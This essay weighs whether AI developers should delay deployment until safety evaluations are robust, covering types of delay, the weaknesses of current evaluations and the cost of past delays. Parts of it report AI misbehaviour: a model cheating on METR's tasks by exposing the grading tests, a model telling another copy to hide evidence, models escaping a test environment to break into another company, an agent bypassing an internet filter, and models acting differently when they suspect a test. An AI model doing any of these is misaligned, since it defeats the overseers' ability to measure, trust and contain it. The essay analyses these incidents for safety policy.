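# Is it worth it to developers to delay AI deployment until safety evaluations are robust?

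## What does it mean to delay deployment until evaluations are robust?

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing them to the public. The tests take time, and their results are often hard to interpret, so a company with a finished model may have to choose between releasing it on the evidence it has and waiting for better evidence. The choice is hardest for frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, because nobody has experience with models that capable. A frontier developer that waits loses revenue and perhaps some of its advantage over rivals. Releasing too soon could, at worst, contribute to a catastrophe that harms people far beyond the company and its customers.

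Deployment means putting a trained model to use, whether by releasing it to customers (external deployment) or by having the company's own staff use it (internal deployment). Many people use the word only for external deployment, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on how to govern internal use, found that in most of the cases it examined "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. A promise to delay deployment can therefore mean delaying only the release to customers, or delaying internal use as well.

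A robust safety evaluation is a test of a model's dangerous abilities or behaviour whose result people can rely on even if the model is very capable, untried in real use or aware of being tested. Current tests don't meet this standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 independent experts helped to write, describes an "evaluation gap" between test results before deployment and risk in real use. It also notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness).

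### From training to general release

To build a new model, a company first collects and cleans data. In pre-training, the model then learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want, penalise those they don't, and alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. Testing is therefore spread over the whole process rather than done once at the end. The result is a set of numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

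A company's own employees usually get a new model before customers do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this internal stage at weeks or months for the most advanced models; for OpenAI's GPT-4 it lasted roughly half a year. The model's work during this stage can be sensitive, and may already include helping to build its successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core infrastructure.

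Before release, safety staff, sometimes with outside testers, check whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. They also try to break its safeguards and look for signs that it pursues goals nobody gave it. If the results are good enough, the developer may then make a restricted release, giving a small group of outsiders early access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out such a plan for the Astra model's advanced cybersecurity abilities, with a group of testers first and wider defensive use later. A restricted release is a partial delay, since the developer learns something from real use while most of the public still waits.

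General release is the last stage. The company can still monitor, change or withdraw a model that customers use through its own servers. But it cannot recall an "open-weight" model, whose weights it has published for download, so it has no later chance to correct a mistaken release.

### Where a delay can fall

A developer can stop before training a stronger model, before letting its staff use one, or before releasing one to customers. Stopping earlier prevents more because it also prevents the later steps.

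If a company delays before training, the stronger model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can steal or misuse it. The company's older models stay in service, where they still earn money and carry whatever risks they had before. The effect on safety research depends on how the company uses its compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) during the pause. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, includes a temporary pause in which companies spend all their compute on serving customers. That version is simple to enforce, but it leaves no compute for safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) also considers a version in which the freed compute goes to safety research. This seems a better use of the time, but inspectors would have to distinguish safety research from work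 that makes models stronger, and much research does both.

Some progress would also continue during a pause on training. The AI Futures Project points out that companies could stockpile data for later runs, and that human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The stock of chips would also keep growing, so a company that paused for a year would resume with more compute than it had when it stopped.

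Stopping before internal use is less drastic. The model exists, but employees cannot use it for their work, and the company cannot use it to speed up its own research. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety document that accompanies the model) describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. It tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A thief could still steal the weights from the company's servers, and running the model to test it carries some danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

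Most people probably take "delaying deployment" to mean the third kind of delay, a delay before release. This keeps the new model away from criminals and careless users outside the company, but the company forgoes the revenue that the model would have brought in. The delay need not slow the company's research, because staff can use the unreleased model every day and the next training run can start on schedule. Companies may also delay release for reasons other than caution. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because release would help their competitors.

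### The dangers of an unreleased model

In January 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made an early case against relying on release decisions alone in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR accepted that testing before release makes sense for cars, toys and medical devices, where the main danger is to the user, and that it can prevent many harms from AI too. But METR argued that a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

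One route is theft. A hostile government or criminal group that steals the weights can use the model however it likes, even if the developer has postponed the launch. METR pointed out that a company can end the danger from internal use or a public release by stopping the use or withdrawing the model, but training is harder to undo because the weights remain worth stealing even if nobody runs the model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* adds that a developer may create a dangerous model by accident and find this out only through testing, by which point the model already exists, even if the developer refuses to release it.

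Employees with privileged access could also use a capable model for their own purposes, and they may have access to versions without the safety filters that customers get. METR also warned that an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, could pursue goals its developers never intended. Inside the company, it might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. Testing only at the point of release would be too late to prevent these harms.

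The last of these warnings was mostly a forecast in January 2025, but there is now some evidence for it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It found that the agents lacked the means to make one hard to shut down, but expected that to change within months. The companies could withdraw silently and redact what they had shared, so this was not a full audit, though it is much better evidence than anyone had a year earlier.

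Delaying release still prevents outside users from causing harm with the model, which for some abilities may be the most important risk. Delaney and colleagues also judge that an unreleased model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, so a delay should not make theft more likely. But a company that delays release while using the model freely in-house addresses only part of the danger.

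### Pauses with a date and delays with a condition

Delays also differ in how they end. A time-limited pause ends on a date the developer sets in advance. For example, a company might finish a model on 1 March and announce that customers will get it on 1 June. It would release the model on that date even if its safety tests had not improved since March.

An indefinite delay has no set end date and lasts until a stated condition is met. Suppose the same company announces instead that it will release the model once an outside laboratory confirms that the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. The laboratory might confirm this in April, two years later, or never. An indefinite delay can therefore turn out shorter than a pause with a set end date.

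Taken literally, waiting "until evaluations are robust" is an indefinite delay that depends on the quality of the tests as well as the model's score. A model might pass every available test and still have to wait because nobody trusts the tests. Developers can also combine a fixed delay with an indefinite one. In August 2026, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in some of its training and a hold on its largest planned run that would last until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

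### Takeoff, hazard and lead

Much of the worry about catastrophe concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to outperforming top human experts at nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff has probably not begun. Progress during it could be very fast, because each model would help to produce the next. AI Futures Project members' median forecasts for the start of takeoff range from 2027 to 2030. In its worked example, the project assumes that takeoff would last a year and a half at full speed. That length is a judgement, since nobody has observed a takeoff.

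Takeoff risk is the probability of an irreversible catastrophe, above all a loss of human control over AI, over the whole of takeoff. Working out how a delay changes this risk requires a measure of the danger at each moment. This measure is the hazard, the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. A death rate works the same way, since it counts only people who are still alive. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent, not 12, because a catastrophe can happen in a later month only if the earlier months passed safely.

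Gan divides the hazard into state hazard, the danger from each month that a model of a given capability is in use, and step hazard, the danger from each advance to a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause in training removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues for as long as people use the existing models. A company that only slows down takes the same steps over a longer time, which adds months of state hazard. Delay improves safety only if researchers learn enough in the extra months to outweigh the extra exposure. Delaying only the release helps even less, because the company can keep training stronger models in the meantime.

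A developer's lead is the time its closest rival would need to reach the developer's present capability, and so roughly how long the developer can stand still before the rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes this lead from the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader had the rival's present capability. The lead can be longer than the lag because a rival that learns from the leader's published methods, or trains its own models on the leader's outputs, loses that help as it closes in on a leader that has stopped. The AI Futures Project puts the United States four to eight months ahead of China in capability, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. These figures compare countries, so they do not show how long one American company could pause before another caught up.

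### Worth it to whom?

A delay is worth it to the developer if the company expects to lose more by releasing now than by waiting. If it waits, it loses sales, customers and part of its lead. If it releases now, it risks accidents, lawsuits and damage to its reputation that better testing might prevent, as well as its own small share of the harm from a catastrophe.

Whether a delay is worth it for society also depends on how it affects people outside the company. Some of them would suffer in a catastrophe despite never having bought the product. Others would have gained from an earlier release, and the Institute for Progress lists faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases among the benefits that a slowdown puts at stake. A delay can therefore be worth it for the company but not for society, or the reverse. A company that bears the whole loss of revenue, but only a small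 part of the harm from a disaster, has reason to release sooner than the public would want. It can also have reason to wait too long, if it gains more by keeping a useful and reasonably safe model to itself.

In both accounts, whether delay is worthwhile depends on four things. The first is how much is lost by waiting, and who bears the loss. The second is how much risk the delay removes, which depends on where it falls and on whether researchers can improve their tests and safeguards during it. The third is the rule for ending the delay, because a set date can arrive before the tests are ready, while a condition may take years to meet. The fourth is how rivals respond, since they may also wait, or may use the time to catch up and release a model that is no better tested.

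## How good are present safety evaluations, and does waiting improve them?

Much of what a developer learns during a delay has to come from safety evaluations, so the value of waiting depends on what is wrong with current tests and whether a few more months would fix it.

### What a robust evaluation needs

A robust evaluation has to meet five requirements. Its tasks must be hard enough that the model fails some of them, because a perfect score shows only that the model's limit lies somewhere higher. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities, which researchers call elicitation, because a model that fails with a clumsy prompt may succeed with better tools or more attempts, and a determined criminal would try both. The model must behave the same way in the test as in ordinary use. Other testers who repeat the work, or analyse the data by a different but reasonable method, should get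 roughly the same answer. Finally, the developer must say beforehand which result would stop the release, because otherwise it could see the score first and then set a pass mark that the model meets.

Developers have probably made the most progress on the last of these. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. An internal advisory group recommends which safeguards are enough, but OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject its advice. OpenAI has therefore decided in advance which abilities require action, but not how much evidence it needs to go ahead.

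A threshold is also of little use if nobody can tell which side of it a model is on. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company studying this speed-up. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, a range that extends well below and well above the threshold.

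Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

### Harder tasks and less time to run them

Many frontier models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer separate a strong model from a dangerous one. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every model scores 95 percent, companies may simply be training on the benchmark. The same July 2026 article, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, reports that the testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To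 build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing.

Testers also have less time. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Several testing groups often share one connection to the model with capped use, so they cannot run large evaluations before launch. Short access mostly harms elicitation, because finding the best prompts and tools takes many attempts. Even a long testing period would miss some capabilities. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi's commentary on an early version of OpenAI's rules, argues that no team can draw out everything that internet users will after release. Developers should therefore set their thresholds below the capability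 level they fear.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said these problems arise because companies choose whether to give testers access, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, a longer delay would not by itself help outside testers, since a company could hold a model back for months and still give them access for only the last few days.

### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

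In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not get a result it trusted. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long people take to do a set of software tasks, then has the model attempt the same tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours.

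GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. On one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests METR would use to mark its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up, although it noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

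The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts. When METR counted them as failures, its standard method, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

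None of these methods is obviously right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

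METR had produced a usable estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, putting its time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. The range was wide, but even its upper end was low enough for METR to call the model a low-risk, incremental improvement.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This judgement seems reasonable, but METR based it on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, rather than on the test it had set out to run. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

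Besides cheating, uncertainty about how long the tasks take people is a source of error in these figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. METR's data are thus better evidence of how fast models are improving than of exactly how capable any one model is, and the second matters more for a release decision.

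Benchmarks can also overstate what a model can do. The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatically marked tasks are tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter time horizons on real research tasks. If so, a developer relying on benchmarks alone might sometimes delay a model that posed little danger. METR has responded to part of this criticism. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers tasks that call for judgement as well as coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks are far longer than those in the original suite.

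### Models that recognise a test

Better tasks do not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental OpenAI training run. One run cannot show how common the problem is in released models, but it suggests that awareness can grow during training.

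Later work is mixed on how much this matters. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that compares how safely models act in single exchanges and when controlling a simulated robot step by step, looked at hazardous tasks in which the model's reasoning was visible. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19 percent of single exchanges and 6 percent of step-by-step episodes. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the rest.

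If the same gap exists in other models, simulated tests make them look safer than they are. But the comparison does not prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour, since the most blatantly dangerous requests may also look the most like tests. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing to pour a substance might be the right answer in a simulated evaluation, then poured it anyway. The low rates may also exclude unstated suspicion, because some companies' models reveal little of their reasoning. The GPT models in the study showed theirs too rarely to support firm claims.

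Training models not to mention tests might not solve the problem. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that evaluation awareness takes several forms, which affect behaviour differently. A model that thinks it is being tested on its abilities may respond differently from one that thinks it is being tested on its ethics. Reducing the overall rate of awareness could therefore leave the harmful forms in place. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models from seven families, also warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness they measure.

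Testing itself has also become dangerous. In July 2026, a test environment failed to contain OpenAI models during safety testing, and they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI has since decided to train frontier models without live internet access, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of its isolated environments. Isolation makes tests safer to run, but it may also make them less like ordinary use and so easier for a model to recognise.

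### What a delay buys

More time can help with several of these problems. With weeks to test a model, testers could try more prompts and tools, write harder tasks, and check each other's results. Developers can also use the time to secure the tests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI used its two-week training pause in August 2026 to strengthen its research environments, attack them as an intruder would, and expand monitoring. While its largest planned run stayed on hold, the company used smaller training runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about how its models behaved.

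Building new tests takes time too, and models improve while testers work. If a test suite takes *T* months to build and time horizons double every *D* months, the horizons of new models grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) before the suite is ready. Recent models' horizons on METR's tasks have doubled roughly every four months, which is faster than the average since 2019. At that pace, horizons would grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, while a team spent six months building a suite. If the frontier model had a horizon of 20 hours when the team began, new models would have reached about 57 hours when it finished.

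| Horizons double every | 3 months to build | 6 months to build | 12 months to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 8 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |

The table includes slower rates because Naam may be right that ability at real work is growing more slowly than benchmark results. On the benchmarks themselves, if METR's doubling time were wrong by 10 percent in either direction, growth over six months would still be between 2.6-fold and 3.2-fold.

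However, a given multiple does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time the task length doubles. Since frontier horizons are now many hours long, a 2.8-fold increase probably represents a real gain in ability.

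Testers can try to design tests for future models. If horizons keep doubling every four months, a suite that takes six months to build and has to last another six needs tasks about eight times as long as the current horizon. Starting from 20 hours, that means tasks of 160 hours. METR times people doing its tasks, so each attempt would take a person four working weeks. Testers would also have to predict the rate of progress correctly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote in March 2026 that forecasts she had made a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

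A delay helps most when the model under test stays the same. If a developer finishes a model in March and holds it until September, testers have six months to build tasks for it while its capabilities stay fixed, although better elicitation may reveal more of them. By September, the developer and its rivals will have newer models that need harder tests. The developer could hold every model for six months so that testers could examine each one properly before release. But its staff would then always be using a newer model than its customers, and that model could already be dangerous inside the company before anyone had tested it as thoroughly.

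This problem grows if AI research speeds up. Rodriguez points out that as models do more of the work of building their successors, each new model arrives sooner and leaves less time to check the one before. AI might eventually help testers keep up. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 come much closer to the required standard than models did a year ago. If AI cut the time needed to build an evaluation from six months to three, the frontier would move 1.7-fold in that time instead of 2.8-fold.

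Some testing can also start earlier, which shortens the delay needed before release. In January 2025 METR recommended that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it and, at a minimum, test for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar approach, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release.

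### Why concealed behaviour is harder

More time is much less certain to help testers detect a model that hides what it is doing. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misconduct somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had not trained the model to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning, and had monitored internal use closely enough to find incidents, which it shared with METR. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch cheating, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power.

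The same reasoning would make a future model with a cleaner record harder to judge. The model might have better intentions, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR already had reason to worry about the second possibility, because in some of OpenAI's incidents the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Repeating the same test would not distinguish the two kinds of model, since both would pass. METR concluded that a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule out concealment, because ruling it out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

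OpenAI has begun to measure how reliably its monitors can spot misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. This may in time give testers better evidence than a lack of observed misbehaviour, but it depends on new research, and nobody knows how long that will take. A delay of a few months is therefore much better justified when a developer is unsure what its model can do than when it is unsure what the model is trying to do. In the second case, the length of the delay matters less than whether anyone is working on methods that could reveal the model's aims.

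### Safety cases and a lower standard

A developer can base its deployment decision on a safety case rather than on one test alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer might argue, for example, that its model could help with a cyberattack but that monitoring and restricted access would stop users from carrying one out. Evaluations would supply some of the evidence, and reviewers could look for the weakest step in the argument.

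In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings unexpected behaviour. By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

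As OpenAI's caution suggests, robust evaluations may never arrive, which is a serious objection to waiting for them. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that mature risk management for AI could easily take decades. Nuclear regulators assess a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core, and drug regulators look for predefined health effects. The possible harms from AI are broader and vaguer. Karnofsky added that it may be impossible to get solid evidence about the most dangerous systems until they exist, when the danger may already be significant. If he is right, a company that waited for proof of safety before training a system might never get that proof.

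Karnofsky proposed adopting imperfect standards early, stating them openly and improving them with use, as technology companies do with their products. He thought critics should focus less on whether a company's first rules were rigorous and more on whether it kept revising them and resolved the questions it had left open. This approach also lets a company relax its rules when a rival is about to launch. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so he is not a neutral judge of how much rigour to demand from them.

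Still, a modest standard that outsiders can check is more useful than an unattainable perfect one. A developer could promise to give outside testers six weeks with a version of the model without guardrails, and to release the model only if different reasonable ways of scoring its cheating gave estimates within a factor of three of each other. GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed in June 2026, since its highest estimate was about 24 times its lowest. Passing would not prove that a model was hiding nothing, but outsiders could see whether the developer had kept its promise.

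## What has delay cost the developers that tried it?

When a developer promises outside testers six weeks with a model, it postpones revenue and gives its rivals six weeks to catch up. Some of its chips and staff may have no planned work, and its investors may object. The testers' bill is small by comparison. Several AI companies have delayed models since 2022, so there is some evidence on each of these effects, although most of it comes from the companies themselves.

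### Testing is the small item

One early published estimate put the cost of safety-testing a model at about $235,000. Training an early version of Google's Gemini cost about $191 million, roughly 800 times as much. Both figures are now out of date. Good tests have become much harder to build, and the software flaws EquiStamp would need for its harder cybersecurity benchmark could cost $1 million to $2 million on their own.

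Suppose that testing a frontier model now costs about $24 million, a hundred times the early estimate. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, according to a Bloomberg figure repeated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). At that rate, the company would take in $24 million in little more than three hours. A developer that cared only about money would therefore gain much more from finishing the tests sooner than from making them cheaper.

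### Releases that developers held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and did not release it to the public until March 2023. In November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which quickly became the best-known AI product in the world. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive".

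Outsiders can check the dates of the delay but not how much it cost Anthropic. If Anthropic had released Claude earlier, it might have won many of the users who went to ChatGPT, or Claude might have remained a little-known product from a small company. Amodei also has some interest in a high estimate, since a larger sacrifice is better evidence of his company's sincerity. He is probably right that the delay was expensive, because Anthropic gave up the chance to be first in a new market and could not get it back.

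A shorter delay came in early 2025. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, a Swedish article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how Anthropic's safety staff raised concerns days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model could give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told them to take the time they needed to assess the risk, and the model turned out to be less dangerous than they had feared. The delay probably cost the company little.

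Anthropic then held back a much more capable model, Mythos, from February to June 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. It let selected organisations use the model in the meantime, and a restricted release like this can reduce what a developer loses by waiting.

In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus that includes accounts for this period. A company must publish a prospectus in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so its figures are more reliable than the run rates that companies give to journalists. The half-year figures are slightly less reliable than the annual ones, because auditors normally examine annual accounts in full and interim accounts less thoroughly.

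Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and $11.56 billion for the second quarter, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. Revenue therefore more than doubled while Anthropic was holding back its strongest model, Mythos, from general sale. It might have grown even faster if Mythos had been on sale, but no set of accounts can show whether it would have.

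The closest thing to an experiment happened in June 2026, when US export controls took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for roughly 18 days. Anthropic could not choose a time when it would lose less money. The company earned about $2.3 billion from all its products in an average 18 days of that quarter. It must have lost much less than that, because its other models stayed on sale and both missing models were new.

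Anthropic's growth then slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third. Sales lost during the interruption cannot explain this, because any revenue lost in June would have lowered second-quarter growth and raised third-quarter growth. The interruption could have caused the slowdown only by driving customers away for longer. Mowshowitz offers more ordinary reasons, including customers' dislike of several Opus models, problems with how Fable retained data, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

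Anthropic held back more releases later in the year. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes at length from a 30 November essay in which Amodei wrote that the company had accepted "costly delays" to both commercial release and internal use. Anthropic had pushed back some launches until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen requests for signs of harmful intent, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

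Amodei did not say how much these delays cost in the passages that Johnson quotes. Outsiders would struggle to estimate the sum, because a launch that the company never announced has no public date from which to measure the delay. Anthropic did not stop releasing models altogether, and it updated both Mythos and Fable in the months before the essay, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News.

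### Pauses in training

A pause in training costs little at first, because the company's existing models keep bringing in revenue. The cost comes months later, when the next model is released late or is weaker than it would have been. This makes training pauses easier to announce than release delays, but it also makes their cost harder to estimate.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 covered the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The hold on its largest planned run lasted until 28 August. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the pause cannot have delayed that launch much. OpenAI said it paused because of the Hugging Face attack and the need for stronger research environments, but outsiders could not verify what it had stopped.

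The pause in September was broader. OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around the filter meant to cut it off from the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Stopping tool use disrupts work in a different way from stopping a training run, because it takes the strongest models away from the engineers and researchers who rely on them every day.

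OpenAI said it would end this pause once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, but it gave no date. Its November statement about slower releases describes its new routine and does not give the date the September pause ended. Without knowing how long the pause lasted, nobody outside the company can estimate what it cost.

News broke on 28 September that OpenAI had also halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's own researchers about unauthorised behaviour. This is the easiest of OpenAI's delays to check, since anyone can see whether a model is on sale. The cost is the extra revenue that GPT-6.1 would have earned over GPT-6, which customers could still buy. That cost may have been modest for the first few weeks, and it would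 have grown as rivals released better models.

Anthropic's longest announced pause in training followed on 30 November. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report, the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Johnson's article says the six-week delay was to the release of a finished model, but the Associated Press and CNN both report that it came before pretraining.

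Anthropic may have already disclosed some or all of this delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October prospectus had disclosed a pretraining delay, which the company attributed to the need for better protection against theft of the model's weights. The six-week delay was also partly meant to protect the weights, so the two may be the same. If they are separate, Anthropic postponed pretraining by a total of more than ten weeks.

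Outsiders can see that Anthropic has announced a delay, but they cannot easily tell whether a training run has begun. The company has given evaluators from METR and other organisations access similar to an employee's, which should help, although auditing a pause has its own problems.

### What Anthropic told its investors

The prospectus is useful because Anthropic wrote it for people deciding whether to buy its shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports the company's warning that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes the company's acknowledgment that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to companies without similar constraints.

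These warnings describe risks rather than measured losses. Companies list every plausible risk in a prospectus, partly so that investors can't later claim they weren't warned, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages. Amodei had a reason to emphasize the cost of delay in his essay, because a call for a slower industry is more persuasive if the author's company has made a real sacrifice. But the prospectus had to attract buyers, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used it to play down how much it would give up for safety. Both documents describe delay as costly despite these different motives, which makes it hard to dismiss the cost as public relations.

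Mowshowitz also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, the company announced the six-week delay without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that he was partly wrong, at least about short delays.

Yeni Şafak reports from the filing that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers evidently move to new models quickly, so a company that stopped releasing them would soon be selling only models that most of its customers would otherwise have replaced.

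### Estimating the postponed revenue

A simple calculation gives the rough size of the loss. Suppose that a developer's run rate would have risen from *R*₀ to *R*₁ and then levelled off, and that a delay of *d* years makes the whole rise happen *d* years later. Each extra dollar of run rate then arrives *d* years late, so the company loses *d* dollars for each dollar of the rise. The total loss is

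*L* = *d* × (*R*₁ − *R*₀).

For a delay of six weeks, *d* is 6/52, or about 0.115. If the run rate would have risen from $65 billion to $100 billion, the loss is 0.115 × $35 billion, or about $4 billion.

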